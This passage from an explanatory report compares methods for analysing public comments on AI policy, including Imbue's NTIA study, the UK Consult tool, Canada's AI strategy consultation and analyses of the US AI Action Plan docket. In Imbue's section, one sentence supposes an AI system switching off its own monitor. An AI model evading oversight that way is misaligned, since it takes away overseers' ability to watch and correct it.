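The AI company Imbue tried several of these designs on the comments about AI accountability that the US telecommunications agency NTIA requested in 2023, and explained publicly why it rejected most of the designs. Imbue's *Methodology for analyzing the individual comments to the NTIA’s AI RFC* covers only submissions from individuals, so the results describe members of the public who chose to write in, few of whom were likely to be experts on AI risk.

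Imbue first asked language models to summarise the comments, but dropped the summaries because they often hid important content and misrepresented commenters' concerns. It then tried a five-point scale, which gave unreliable answers, partly because nobody could define "some concern" consistently across questions. Open questions such as "What does the author do for a living?" produced answers that were hard to process, so the team replaced that one with two yes-or-no questions, asking whether the author claims to work in a creative field and whether the author claims to be a programmer.

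Even yes-or-no questions needed a lot of revision. The team drafted a list based on its own guesses about commenters' concerns and had a model answer every question for every comment. It then picked 18 comments of varying length as a test set, so that the model had answered each question "yes" for at least one comment and "no" for at least one other. Ten paid participants from the online platform Prolific and Imbue's staff answered the questions for each comment. Whenever the participants disagreed, or most of them chose "unsure", the team rewrote or removed the question. For instance, "loss of privacy or misuse of personal or restricted data" became "loss of privacy". The team repeated this until people agreed on every question for all 18 comments. The agreed answers became the gold set, the standard for judging both the model and later participants.

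The final list had 15 questions, some about the commenter and others about concerns such as job loss, copyright, cyberterrorism, or AI systems behaving out of control. Imbue left out 64 submissions because they were duplicates, not in English, images only, shorter than 75 characters or longer than 20,000, which left 1,198. GPT-4 answered each question at least three times for each comment, and Imbue used the most common answer. Asking GPT-4 to reason before answering did not help. It tended to find evidence that wasn't in the comment, and when the prompt also told it to criticise its own reasoning, it answered "unsure" far more often. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this finding may not apply to current models.

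Imbue then recruited a larger crowd of 406 Prolific participants, who labelled 929 comments. Each participant read six comments at a time, one from the gold set and five others, and three people read each batch. Imbue left out comments over 2,000 characters so that participants wouldn't have to read very long documents. Participants also answered two questions that the model didn't. The first asked how optimistic the author was, and the second, which served as an "other" code, asked whether the author raised any concern missing from the list.

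GPT-4 matched the gold set's answers slightly more often than the crowd's most common answers did, but the difference may have been chance. Both reported a concern that wasn't there more often than they missed one that was. Crowd members agreed most on whether the commenter was an artist or a software developer, and least on whether the commenter worried that AI lacks human values or would behave out of control. This is awkward for anyone studying AI risk, because the last two questions are the closest to catastrophic risk.

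Several features of the study make the agreement look better than it would be on a new docket. The team kept only questions that people had already answered alike, tuned its prompt on the same 18 comments it used for the final score, and excluded participants whose answers strayed too far from the gold set or from the other two readers. The gold set is also so small that a model that was wrong 15% of the time would still get all 18 comments right on a given question about one time in twenty. The study still has value. Imbue reported the whole procedure, including its failures, while most organisations that publish model-written summaries report much less.

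The tendency towards false positives matters mainly for rare concerns. Suppose 24 of 1,200 comments (2%) express a concern, and the model finds all of them but also wrongly answers "yes" for 3% of the others. It would report 59 comments, or nearly 5%, and more than half would be mistakes. With the same error rate, a concern that 60% of commenters share would be measured at 61%.

Imbue's *The need for trust* reports that copyright and personal economic losses were the most common concerns. Deepfakes, misinformation and the values of AI systems came up considerably less often. Three quarters of commenters called for regulation. Two thirds described harm to a group of people, while only 9% described harm they had suffered themselves. Artists made up 21% of commenters but about 1.6% of the US workforce, which helps to explain the interest in copyright. The comments were also addressed to NTIA,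 which is part of the Department of Commerce, and this helps to explain it too.

Imbue points out that commenters may care about issues they didn't mention. The same caution applies to its finding that "only 16% thought that regulating AI would be difficult". That figure is the share of comments that expressed this concern. Most of the other 84% probably didn't mention the subject, whereas a survey could have asked them about it.

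The final run took about eight hours and cost around $1,000. Over the whole project, Imbue spent about $4,000 on human labelling and a similar amount on model fees. Model prices have fallen sharply since, so human labelling would now be most of the cost. Imbue also warns that its method would miss the handful of comments that may have been exceptionally insightful, so it recommends reading unusual and high-quality submissions directly as well. For example, if one expert in 200 notices that the AI system can switch off its own monitor, she might get a "yes" for "AI systems will behave out of control", the same label as someone who mentioned a science fiction film.

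### The US health department's comment pilot

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) tried a pipeline on comments about a proposed rule for Head Start, the federal programme for young children from poor families. *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule*, an entry in the department's inventory of AI uses, describes the design. A language model tagged segments of the comments by topic, sentiment and intent, such as asking a question or making a suggestion. Policy experts had chosen most of the topics. The model also drafted a summary for each topic. Staff of the Office of Head Start then went through the comments topic by topic and revised the drafts. The department retired the system in February 2024.

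The design suits rulemaking, where officials have to answer significant comments but don't have to count votes. A list of every passage containing a question or suggested change is a useful starting point for those answers. The serious error here is missing a good argument, which could expose the rule to a legal challenge. If the model files an argument about transport costs under "staff pay", the official handling transport may never see it.

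The inventory entry gives no accuracy scores, so outsiders can't tell how often that happened. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) note in *When Models Disagree* that the department's main safeguard was human review. For another of its tools, which sorts comments on a proposed rule by theme, HHS states that the law requires staff to review every comment manually. That tool therefore changes only the order in which staff read the comments and perhaps their speed.

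The department's disease control agency has also worked on a tool that detects whether each commenter supports or opposes a proposed rule. HHS's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments* explains that the tool uses a general language model because a classifier trained on comments about one rule may not work on the next. It lists documentation of the evaluation data as missing or unavailable.

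Stance is probably easier for language models to classify than theme. Najera and colleagues gave four models 1,260 comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to take part in the federal food aid programme. The models chose from 17 themes that experts had drawn up. On 150 comments the researchers had labelled themselves, the models got the stance right 91–93% of the time but the theme only 41–70% of the time, depending on the model. An agency that tested only for stance could report high accuracy and still have a poor account of why people objected.

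### The UK government's Consult tool

Consult is a tool built by the Incubator for AI, a team inside the UK government, and its evaluation is more detailed than most. Makinson and colleagues tested it on a live Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. According to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*, 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations responded, so the test used opinions from the public and interested bodies on a subject far from AI.

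Consult first produces a long list of themes from all the answers to a question, then condenses it. In the Scottish test, officials who worked on the policy reviewed both lists and asked for themes to be merged, split, added or reworded. A language model then assigned one or more of the approved themes to each answer. Six reviewers divided up the answers and corrected the model's assignments by ticking or unticking boxes.

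Makinson and colleagues scored the tool with F1, a measure that penalises both missed themes and wrong ones. For a single answer it is

F1 = 2 × correct themes / (2 × correct themes + wrong themes + missed themes)

If Consult assigned themes A and B and the reviewer settled on A, B and C, Consult got two themes right and missed one, so F1 is 0.8. The average F1 over all answers was 0.76, and reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of answers. In an earlier test, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose identical themes for 62% of answers. By this measure, Consult agreed with reviewers only slightly less than the two reviewers agreed with each other.

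The comparison somewhat favours Consult. Reviewers saw the tool's themes before making their own decisions, and someone who would have ticked C may leave D in place if D looks reasonable. That would raise agreement without improving the labels. Having reviewers label a few hundred answers with no themes ticked in advance would show how much this matters. The reviewers do seem to have taken the job seriously, since they spent longer on long answers and made more changes to them. At the median time of 23 seconds per answer, checking a docket of 10,068 comments would take about 64 hours, compared with 336 hours at two minutes each. The real figure would be higher, because nearly a quarter of the answers took a minute or more.

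The evaluation concludes that the corrections had a negligible effect on the overall ranking of themes, which it considers the main influence on policy. On average, a theme moved about one place or less, but in four of the six questions one theme moved four or five places. The question that the evaluation uses as an illustration also supports its conclusion less well than it first appears to.

| Second question of the consultation | Theme A | Theme B | Theme C |
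|---|---|---|---|
| Answers assigned by Consult | 318 | 277 | 109 |
| Removed by reviewers | 84 | 18 | 2 |
| Added by reviewers | 16 | 70 | 35 |
| Final count | 250 | 329 | 142 |

As Makinson and colleagues say, the three most common themes are the same for Consult and the reviewers. But a minister who asked for the single most common view would have been told A based on Consult's counts and B based on the reviewers'. The errors didn't cancel out, because they were concentrated in a few themes whose definitions Consult and the reviewers applied differently. That makes them easier to fix, since an official could check the first fifty answers assigned to each theme and reword the definitions that cause errors.

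Over all the questions, reviewers added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, so Consult more often missed a theme than wrongly assigned one. In Imbue's study, GPT-4 erred in the other direction, though Imbue had seen the opposite bias with earlier prompts and a different model. Language models therefore have no standard bias that an analyst can correct for, so she has to measure the errors of her own pipeline on her own material.

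Consult was weakest at identifying reasons that were missing from its list of themes. It could label an answer "Other" if the reason wasn't on the list, or "No Reason Given" if the answer contained no clear reason. It used "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", because the person had given a reason that wasn't on the list. Reviewers also used "Other" for generally negative answers or when they had forgotten an existing theme, so not every "Other" was a new idea. But they later said that Consult's original long list had contained most of the missing themes, which were lost when the model shortened it.

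Reviewers were impressed by the first list of themes and felt it reduced their own bias, although they found revising it slow and demanding. They hoped to check only a share of the answers once they had more confidence in the tool. When it published the results, the UK government said officials would always review the themes and how Consult had sorted the responses into them. If officials come to check only a sample, a random sample would show how common errors are but would catch few of the mistakes affecting rare themes. Also reading every response labelled "Other" or "No Reason Given" would help catch those mistakes.

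### The open letter against generative AI

Some qualitative researchers object to such tools on principle, however well the tools perform. *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025) is an open letter on behalf of 419 experienced researchers from 32 countries. Its writers also include Clarke, Deborah Lupton and Michelle Fine.

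The letter makes three arguments. First, in a passage that De Paoli quotes, it describes generative AI as simulated intelligence that is "incapable of meaning making". A model can produce the sentence "safety depends on someone saying no", but on this view it doesn't understand the sentence or mean anything by it. Second, the letter argues that a model has no background or assumptions of its own to examine, so using one for reflexive analysis would contradict the method, even if the themes it produced looked good. Third, it rejects the technology as harmful, on grounds of social and environmental justice.

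Within interpretive research, the argument about method is the hardest to answer. If a theme's value comes from a particular person's engagement with the texts, a theme produced without that engagement lacks that value, however good its F1 score. But the argument covers less than the letter's critics sometimes suggest. It doesn't take a reflexive researcher to answer Imbue's question about whether a commenter claims to be an artist, and most of Consult's second stage is also ordinary classification. The argument from harm applies to any use of the technology, including counting artists. Its strength in such cases depends on how much harm a few dollars' worth of computing does, compared with what a government could do with the hours it saves.

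De Paoli thinks the question of meaning is the wrong one. Following Alan Turing, who proposed replacing the question of whether machines think with a test of how they behave, he asks whether a model and a researcher working together can produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. That answers the objection for someone who wants a usable summary, but not for someone who sees the researcher's own engagement as the purpose. De Paoli also replies to the complaint that models are opaque by pointing out that people trust aeroplanes without understanding them. But aeroplanes have a long safety record, and a pipeline that a ministry assembled last month does not.

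Three replies in 2026 came from researchers who want to keep reflexive work but reject the ban. In *Beyond Binary Positions*, Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) argue that a total rejection would cut qualitative research off from developments elsewhere. They compare generative AI to the software researchers have long used to store and sort their codes, and consider it legitimate as support if the researcher keeps close control. The comparison suits tasks like finding every passage where an expert mentions regulators, but it works less well when the model proposes the themes, because the older programs mostly stored interpretations the researcher had already made.

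Greenhalgh (2026), in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the letter's worries about meaning, reflexivity, bias and environmental harm, but doesn't think they justify rejecting every use. She proposes asking who has epistemic authority, meaning whose judgment decides the findings, and distinguishes analysis led by AI from analysis led by people. An interviewer who writes her own account and then asks a model for passages that contradict it keeps that authority. This use could also make the search for contrary cases, a weak point of close reading, more thorough. A ministry that publishes a model's summary of a docket after correcting only the grammar gives up that authority. Consult falls between these cases, because officials approve the themes and correct the labels but start from the model's proposals each time.

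Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, object that the letter treats generative AI as a single thing. They describe it as a varied group of models, many of them open, which researchers can configure for their own purposes, and place it within a longer history of analysing text by computer. They think these models' sensitivity to context suits qualitative work, and they ask researchers to be reflexive about the technology as well as about themselves. Their point weakens any general conclusion from Copilot's invented quotations, because one chatbot's failure on one prompt is weak evidence about a model that a researcher has set up and tested. Using open models would also partly address worries about depending on large companies, but a researcher who switches to a small one has to check that it can handle her material, because some of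 them interpret sarcasm badly.

None of the three replies argues that a model should do reflexive analysis alone, so the two sides are closer than the word "reject" suggests. They disagree about whether a researcher who lets a model suggest codes, quotations or contrary cases is still interpreting for herself. A researcher could test part of this by writing her themes before she sees the model's, and keeping both versions in her audit trail. For the summaries that ministers read, the dispute mostly concerns who decides the themes, and has little bearing on whether a model can correctly record that a commenter wants AI regulated.

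## Two AI consultations analysed by several methods

Two government consultations on AI policy, one in the United States in early 2025 and one in Canada that October, have each been analysed by several methods. Any disagreement between summaries of the same consultation must come from the texts the analysts picked, the question they asked or the method they used, rather than from differences in the commenters' views. Most respondents were members of the public, and neither government asked how likely AI is to cause a disaster.

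### The Canadian ministry's summary

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal ministry for industry, sought input for a new national AI strategy. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports that more than 11,300 participants gave over 64,600 responses to 26 questions, an average of fewer than six each. About 83% took part as individuals. Just over half (52%) described themselves as interested Canadians, 19% as business representatives and 13% as academics or researchers. The consultation's web page, *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, gives the share working in IT, technology or cybersecurity as 35%. Only the full report states that this is 35% of the 1,860 participants (about 16% of the total) who named a sector.

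The ministry also appointed a task force of 28 experts from universities, companies and non-profits, who wrote 32 reports.

The questions leaned towards economic growth. Three of the 26 concerned safe AI and public trust, and three more concerned security. Most of the others asked how to help Canadian AI research and companies, including one about which supports would make the country's champions "own the podium". No question asked whether participants wanted more AI. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa reports in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that civil society groups who objected to the process said they would boycott it. They held their own People's Consultation, whose submissions are not in the ministry's data. It drew 65 submissions, several of them about job loss, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026).

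ISED first processed the responses with SimpleSurvey, a survey tool that analyses sentiment, keywords and topics. It then built a pipeline to clean the responses and sort them into themes and subthemes. The pipeline used four language models, one each from Google (Gemini Flash), Anthropic (Claude Haiku), OpenAI (GPT-5 nano) and Cohere (Command A). Staff reviewed the results at several stages. Outside researchers suggested a way of using the expert reports to refine the search for "meaningful minority opinions". Some of the models' text went into the published summary word for word. ISED says this approach saved months of work and made the reporting "unbiased".

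ISED also says its staff made sure the pipeline had "at least a 90% success rate" in assigning responses to specific intents, but it doesn't define success. If reviewers checked a sample and accepted nine labels in ten, up to about 6,460 of the 64,600 responses could have the wrong label. Without a breakdown by theme, nobody can tell whether the errors are spread evenly or concentrated in a few subtle themes. The evaluation of the UK's Consult tool, by comparison, showed how many labels reviewers had added and removed.

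The summary also gives no counts for any theme. Its claim that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to attract AI talent could describe 8,000 people or 800. The prompts are missing too. Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist, adds in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that ISED doesn't explain why it needed four models instead of one or two. Four models could have been useful, because the responses they labelled differently are probably the ambiguous ones, but the ministry published nothing about how often the labels differed. Attard-Frost also points out that respondents could not opt out of having language models process their answers.

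Scassa compares the body of the summary with its conclusion. In the body, respondents want "meaningful regulation" and, for generative AI, strict rules with penalties. In the conclusion, she finds only regulatory clarity, streamlined frameworks and a "general consensus" that public trust depends on measures such as certification standards, independent audits and AI literacy programmes. She suspects this consensus suits a government already heading that way. Her criticism is slightly too strong, since the conclusion also mentions strict liability laws, under security. The introduction also lists risk-based regulation among five key themes, which *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026) repeats for clients of the law firm Baker McKenzie. But the conclusion does omit the penalties, and without counts a reader can't know whether ISED dropped a common demand or a rare one.

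Scassa does credit ISED for publishing the raw responses and the expert reports alongside the summary. Her colleagues and journalists could check the summary immediately, without making access to information requests.

### BetaKit's keyword count

In *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, the Canadian technology news site BetaKit used the published responses to supply some of the missing numbers. It took four themes from the ministry's summary: economic growth, productivity, ethical harms and environmental harms. It found common terms in the responses with a text-analysis tool, and staff refined these into keywords for each theme. A short program then counted the entries in which the keywords appeared.

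| What BetaKit counted | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Language about economic benefits (headline figure) | 35.6% |
| Language about AI harms (headline figure) | 34.6% |
| Economic growth | 35% |
| Ethical harms | 32% |
| Environmental harms | 27% |
| Productivity | 21% |

The first two rows show the widely noticed comparison, and the other four show the separate themes. BetaKit doesn't explain how it combined the themes into the headline figures. If "AI harms" covers every entry with an ethical or an environmental keyword, only 2.6% of entries can have an environmental keyword without an ethical one. About nine in ten of the entries that mention the environment would then also mention ethics, which is possible but would be surprising. The article also doesn't define an entry. If an entry is one answer to one question, a participant who answered twenty questions counts twenty times.

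A keyword count can't show whether someone is for or against something. "Privacy" is one of BetaKit's keywords for harm, so a participant who wrote that strong privacy laws help Canadian companies win customers would count as raising a harm. "Automation" is a keyword for productivity, so a participant who wrote that she had lost her job to automation would count towards productivity. Someone who wrote "they cloned my voice and sold it" might not count towards anything.

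The questions also influenced which words people used. One asked how to keep Canadian research "globally competitive and ethically grounded", and people answering it would tend to write "ethical" whether or not they were worried. Another asked about the "business enabling environment". In BetaKit's count, "ethics" was the most common word family and "environment" was the sixth most common. BetaKit gives only examples of its keywords, so readers can't check whether it counted remarks about the business environment as concern for the natural environment.

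BetaKit took its themes from the ministry's summary, so it would also have missed any concern that the ministry's pipeline had lost. Neither ISED's summary nor BetaKit's four themes include loss of human control over AI. Some of the 11,300 participants may still have raised it, and anyone could check by searching the published responses.

BetaKit also argues that the ministry may have exaggerated the importance of productivity, since the section on adopting AI comes second in the summary. But the sections follow the order of the questionnaire, so their position doesn't show how common a view was.

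In the count, words about harm were about as common as words about economic benefits, even though most of the questions were about growth. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who took part in an earlier federal consultation, told BetaKit that harm prevention usually gets a little more attention in such exercises. She also defended the ministry's summary, saying its purpose is to give a flavour of the discussion. That standard is reasonable for describing a range of topics, but not for claiming a "general consensus", which depends on how many people agree.

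### Four readings of the expert reports

The 32 expert reports allow a closer comparison because they are short enough for one person to read. ISED summarised them with the same pipeline it had used for the public's responses. The law professor Michael Geist uploaded all 32 to ChatGPT and Perplexity for *An Illusion of Consensus* and asked for the main themes and areas of disagreement. A BetaKit reporter read all 348 pages for *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* and picked out the most compelling ideas from each task force member. Jaxson Khan, a former policy adviser to the ministry, read some of the reports and posted his impressions online.

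Geist found that the experts had repeatedly described Canada's problem as a failure to turn good research into products, and had warned that slow government decisions were making it worse. The ministry's summary treats each subject as one priority among several and includes little of that urgency. Geist's most important finding, on risk, is that nearly all the experts agreed that people need to trust AI before they will use it, but disagreed about regulation. Some wanted to regulate quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and put Canadian companies at a disadvantage.

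BetaKit's reporter found the same division. Mary Wells, dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo, wanted "red lines" for uses whose risks are too severe and poorly understood. She also wanted an independent AI regulator or commissioner to monitor the government's own use of AI. Doyin Adeyemi, a law and business student, also called for "no go areas" and for a law to protect young people from chatbots. Daniel Debow, chair of the advocacy group Build Canada, wanted "clear and lightweight" rules and asked the government not to revive its failed AI bill. David Naylor of the University of Toronto opposed new AI agencies.

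ISED's summary reports "widespread support" for ethical safeguards and for streamlined regulatory frameworks with tiered risk assessments. Debow would welcome "streamlined" and Wells would welcome "tiered", but Geist is right that the summary omits their disagreement about whether Canada needs new rules.

His argument is weaker on government purchasing. He says the summary doesn't engage with the issue, but it repeatedly recommends that the government act as an early customer and modernise how it buys. It does omit the claim that purchasing should replace many grants. Sonia Sennik of the start-up programme Creative Destruction Lab asked for "procurement over grants", and James Neufeld of the company Samdesk wrote that grants tie up talent in "zombie" companies.

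Geist's results differ from ISED's partly because the instructions differed. ISED used its models to "identify common themes", while Geist asked his to look for disagreement as well, and the results roughly matched those requests. Geist also gave his models all the documents at once, which makes it hard to trace a claim to its source, so the reporter's reading is important support for his conclusion. Khan reached a similar view, and is quoted in BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* (2026) as saying that the "diagnosis is often remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions are not".

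BetaKit's list gives about three ideas for each expert, and none mentions AI systems escaping human control or causing mass deaths. Sam Ramadori heads LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety, but his entry is about international cooperation and investment. We can't tell from the list whether the experts wrote little about catastrophic risk or the reporter found other ideas more compelling for readers of a business technology site. Joelle Pineau of the AI company Cohere warned instead that a backlash could destroy many of the investments if the government doesn't tackle negative public opinion about AI.

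Canada published its strategy later in 2026. The commitments listed in *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) include a public supercomputer by 2031, nearly 200 funded research chairs instead of 130, and an international alliance whose work would include safety evaluations. Several experts had asked for more computing power and research chairs. But BetaKit noted that the minister and prime minister had argued for much of what is in the summary before the consultation, so the match is weak evidence that the consultation influenced the strategy.

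### The US AI Action Plan docket

In February 2025 the White House science office asked for comments on which policies an AI Action Plan should prioritise to sustain America's "AI dominance" and avoid unnecessary burdens on companies. Officials removed duplicates and off-topic submissions before publishing the 10,068 responses, according to the docket page, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* (2025). Analysts therefore can't count how many people sent identical letters, which would be a sign of organised concern.

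The think tank IFP found that 9,313 responses (93%) came from individuals and that about 95% of those concerned AI and copyright, often its effects on artists. It used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations, which appear to come mostly or entirely from the 721 organisational submissions it had singled out, and tagged each with one or more of 20 topics. Infrastructure had 1,129 recommendations. Evidence of AI's risks had 605, or about one in eight, including calls for standard risk tests, incident reporting and research into how AI models work. Developers of the most advanced AI tended to avoid that topic.

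In *Listening at Scale*, Tim Meyers (2025) published the prompts behind the Microsoft pipeline described earlier, which both summarised and scored each comment. At first he scored only factual accuracy and quality of argument. Many individuals' comments scored low on both because they were short and angry, so he added a score for passion to avoid screening them out. The models classified 86% of responses as negative in tone, but Meyers's first post doesn't count how many people feared each risk.

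### Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka's six worldviews

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper, combined close reading with automatic classification. They chose 45 submissions to read in depth: 16 from large technology companies, five from smaller ones, four from venture capital investors, six from industry associations, three from companies outside technology, and 11 from universities, advocacy groups and think tanks. A language model then classified the whole docket by type of organisation and by worldview. The six worldviews came from their earlier work:

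- Accelerationists want speed and little regulation.
- Responsible AI advocates want fairness, transparency and accountability.
- Open AI innovators support open-source models and shared data.
- Safety advocates want to reduce long-term and catastrophic risks.
- Public interest AI supporters focus on rights, consent and inclusion.
- National security hawks treat AI as a strategic asset.

Each comment could have a primary and a secondary worldview. In a preliminary test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed about 99% of the time on the type of organisation and 85% on worldview. The team chose Gemini because it cost much less, and then refined the prompt with examples and rules for close cases. Of the 9,583 comments they kept, 9,318 were in the "civil society" group, so giving every comment that label would be right 97% of the time, which makes the 99% agreement less impressive. The team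 corrected a few mistakes by hand but reports no accuracy against human labels for worldviews.

The main division is between the technology industry and civil society. Companies mostly want a single, light set of federal rules, preferably voluntary, while civil society groups want legal accountability and redress for people who are harmed. Industry is also divided, and Carvão and colleagues class OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as accelerationists and IBM and Microsoft as responsible AI advocates. Safety advocacy is largely absent from the industry's submissions, with Anthropic the main exception.

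The "civil society" label covers very different respondents. In the full classification it includes almost all the individuals, but also JPMorgan and every trade association. The close reading covers no individuals, so the claim that civil society emphasises accountability rests mainly on a few organisations and should not be extended to the 9,000 or so people who mostly wrote about copyright. Carvão and colleagues call the docket a "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI", although respondents chose to write in.

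The published prompt shows how the categories affected the result. Under one rule, the model should label a comment "national security hawk" if it emphasises American leadership in international competition. But the government had asked how to sustain American dominance, so organisations that answered in the same terms would get this label whether or not defence was their main concern. Under another rule, the model should not classify such comments as responsible AI, even if they mention risk governance, unless they clearly focus on fairness or ethics.

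None of the six worldviews fits someone who wants AI development to stop. The model flagged 485 comments to discard as unserious, off-topic or too vague. One commenter asked the government to bring data centres to Utah, and another wrote that AI has "no place in the future of America". The second position is clear, even if it gives the government little to act on. Another 463 comments stayed in the data without a valid second label. According to the paper, many of these commenters called AI training theft, and some wanted to halt development. Carvão and colleagues deserve credit for describing these comments, which would otherwise have appeared only as gaps in the data. They also published the extracted data, so others can try adding a seventh category.

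The paper's account of safety advocates is narrow as well. It discusses Anthropic and Intel, although Intel's section is mostly about secure hardware. The account leaves out another of the 45 submissions, from the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for laws against catastrophic AI risks.

### Comparing the comments with the final plan

The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared it with the 755 comments that did not come from individuals. Subtracting IFP's 9,313 individuals from 10,068 also leaves 755, so IAPP's and IFP's samples of organisations probably overlap almost completely.

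IAPP sorted the plan's contents by whether they matched major trends in these comments. Spending on AI education, data centres and energy matched, as did cooperation between government and business. The campaign against "woke AI" and the pressure on states with strict AI laws seemed to come mainly from the administration. The plan left out guidance on copyright, a national privacy law and guardrails on high-risk uses of AI, which were all common requests. IAPP found only small concessions on risk, such as support for evaluating AI systems and for research into how they work.

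IAPP uses words such as "countless" and "numerous" instead of saying how many of the 755 organisations raised each issue. It also had an interest in the outcome. An editor's note to Andrews's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* discloses that IAPP had filed its own comment. Its finding about privacy may still be right, and anyone can check that the plan proposes no privacy law, but IAPP's interest is a reason to want a count of how many organisations asked for one.

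Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, later cleaned the letters in the docket and used software to apply topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts and treats each group as a topic. They also counted word frequencies, and compared the topics of individuals, academics and the private sector with those in the plan. Individuals expressed strong concerns about the impact of AI on life, while other groups were more concerned with AI development. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and represented individuals' concerns less.

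This fits IAPP's finding that copyright, the main subject of individuals' comments, is missing from the plan. But similar topics don't show that the comments influenced the plan. The president had ordered the removal of barriers to American AI leadership in January 2025, before anyone commented, and many companies wanted the same thing. Better evidence of influence would be a policy that commenters requested, the administration had not previously favoured, and the plan then included. Topic modelling also shares a weakness with BetaKit's keywords, because it may well assign the same topic to a letter that praises export controls and one that attacks them.

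### Real conflicts and different questions

Only two of the apparent disagreements are clear conflicts about the same material. The first is whether Canada's experts broadly agreed about regulation. ISED's summary suggests they did, while Geist and BetaKit's reporter found that they didn't, and the reports support the latter finding.

The analyses also differ on how many of the American comments had any substance. IFP describes over 90% of individuals' submissions, more than 8,300, as extremely short and non-substantive. Carvão and colleagues discarded only 485 comments from the whole docket. They kept any substantive opinion on AI policy, while IFP was looking for policy ideas, so a comment like "stop companies training on my drawings" might count for them but not for IFP. Different definitions probably explain most of the gap, but officials who read only IFP's analysis could conclude that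 they can safely ignore nearly all the individuals.

Other differences arise only because the analysts counted different things. IFP's 9,313 individuals and Carvão and colleagues' 9,318 civil society comments are similar totals for different sets of comments, since the second includes hundreds of organisations and leaves out the discarded comments. IFP's 605 recommendations about evidence of risk are consistent with the finding that safety advocacy is rare in industry. IFP included universities and think tanks, and a request for routine testing could count towards the 605 without mentioning catastrophe.

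| Analysis and whose opinion it covers | What it reported about AI risk | What it left out | Conflict or different question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISED: Canadian public and experts | Concerns about bias, privacy, jobs, the environment and security | Counts, and the experts' split over regulation | Real conflict with Geist and BetaKit's reporter |
| BetaKit's keyword count: mostly the Canadian public | Harm words in 34.6% of entries | Whether people were for or against, and any concern outside four themes | Different question: which words people used |
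| Geist: Canadian experts | Agreement that trust matters, disagreement about rules | How many experts were on each side | Real conflict with ISED |
| BetaKit's reporter: Canadian experts | Proposals for red lines and a regulator, and opposition to new rules | Most of each expert's argument | Real conflict with ISED |
| IFP: mainly US organisations | 605 of 4,784 recommendations on evidence of risks | Most of what individuals wrote | Real conflict with Carvão and colleagues over which comments have substance |
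| Meyers: everyone in the US docket | 86% of comments negative | Which risks people feared | Different question: tone |
| Carvão and colleagues: everyone in the US docket, with 45 organisations read closely | Little safety advocacy in industry apart from Anthropic | A category for people who reject AI | Real conflict with IFP over which comments have substance |
| IAPP: 755 US organisations | Many requests for guardrails, few of which reached the plan | Counts, and most individuals | Different question: what the plan adopted |
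| Karakanta and colleagues: US individuals and organisations | Individuals worried about AI's impact on life, and the plan was closer to the private sector | Whether the comments influenced the plan | Different question: which topics overlap |

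## Which methods keep minority views and outliers

ISED's summary left out the Canadian experts' disagreement about regulation, and Carvão and colleagues had no category for people who reject AI altogether. Whether these omissions are faults depends on whether the reader wants to know how many people hold each view or to see every distinct argument, however few people make it.

### Proportion or a guaranteed place

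People who favour proportion point out that readers take space as a sign of support. If 190 of 200 experts expect a safety test to work and ten don't, a summary with one paragraph for each side will make the panel look evenly split. Guaranteeing a place for every distinct argument also gives somebody the power to decide which arguments are distinct. A lobby group could divide one complaint into five and get five paragraphs.

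People who favour guaranteeing minority views a place in the summary reply that the number of people who make an argument is poor evidence of its quality, especially if the others haven't thought about it. US agencies must answer a significant comment even if only one person sends it. A minister who asks how AI could cause a disaster needs a list of the ways, including any that only 3% of experts have thought of, because those may be the ones nobody is preparing for.

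The two positions lead to different scores for the same text. Gudiño-Rosero scores statements that a language model writes to bridge factions of lawmakers. The score, called coverage, is the share of factions whose average rating of the statement reaches a set threshold. In a toy example, four factions have five, four, two and two members, and a statement satisfies the two largest. Its coverage is 0.5, although it satisfies nine of the 13 people (69%). A statement that satisfied only the two smallest factions would also score 0.5, while satisfying four people (31%). Coverage also tends to favour long statements, because they have room to mention more factions.

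American agencies answer a larger share of arguments than of individual comments. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million comments on US federal rules from 2016 to 2026 and uses software to match them with the agencies' replies. It groups near-identical comments, so that a letter thousands of people copied from a campaign website counts once. The software linked about 18% of all comments to a reply, but between 27% and 87% of the groups, depending on the agency.

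### What DeliberationBank measured

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* contains the most detailed test of how language models treat minority views. It introduces a dataset called DeliberationBank, whose opinions come from members of the US public, not experts.

The researchers asked ten questions on subjects such as tipping, refugees and health insurance, and 300 people answered each one. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these answers. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including representativeness, or how well the summary reflected the rater's view. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They then used its scores, which range from 0 to 1, to compare summaries by 18 models.

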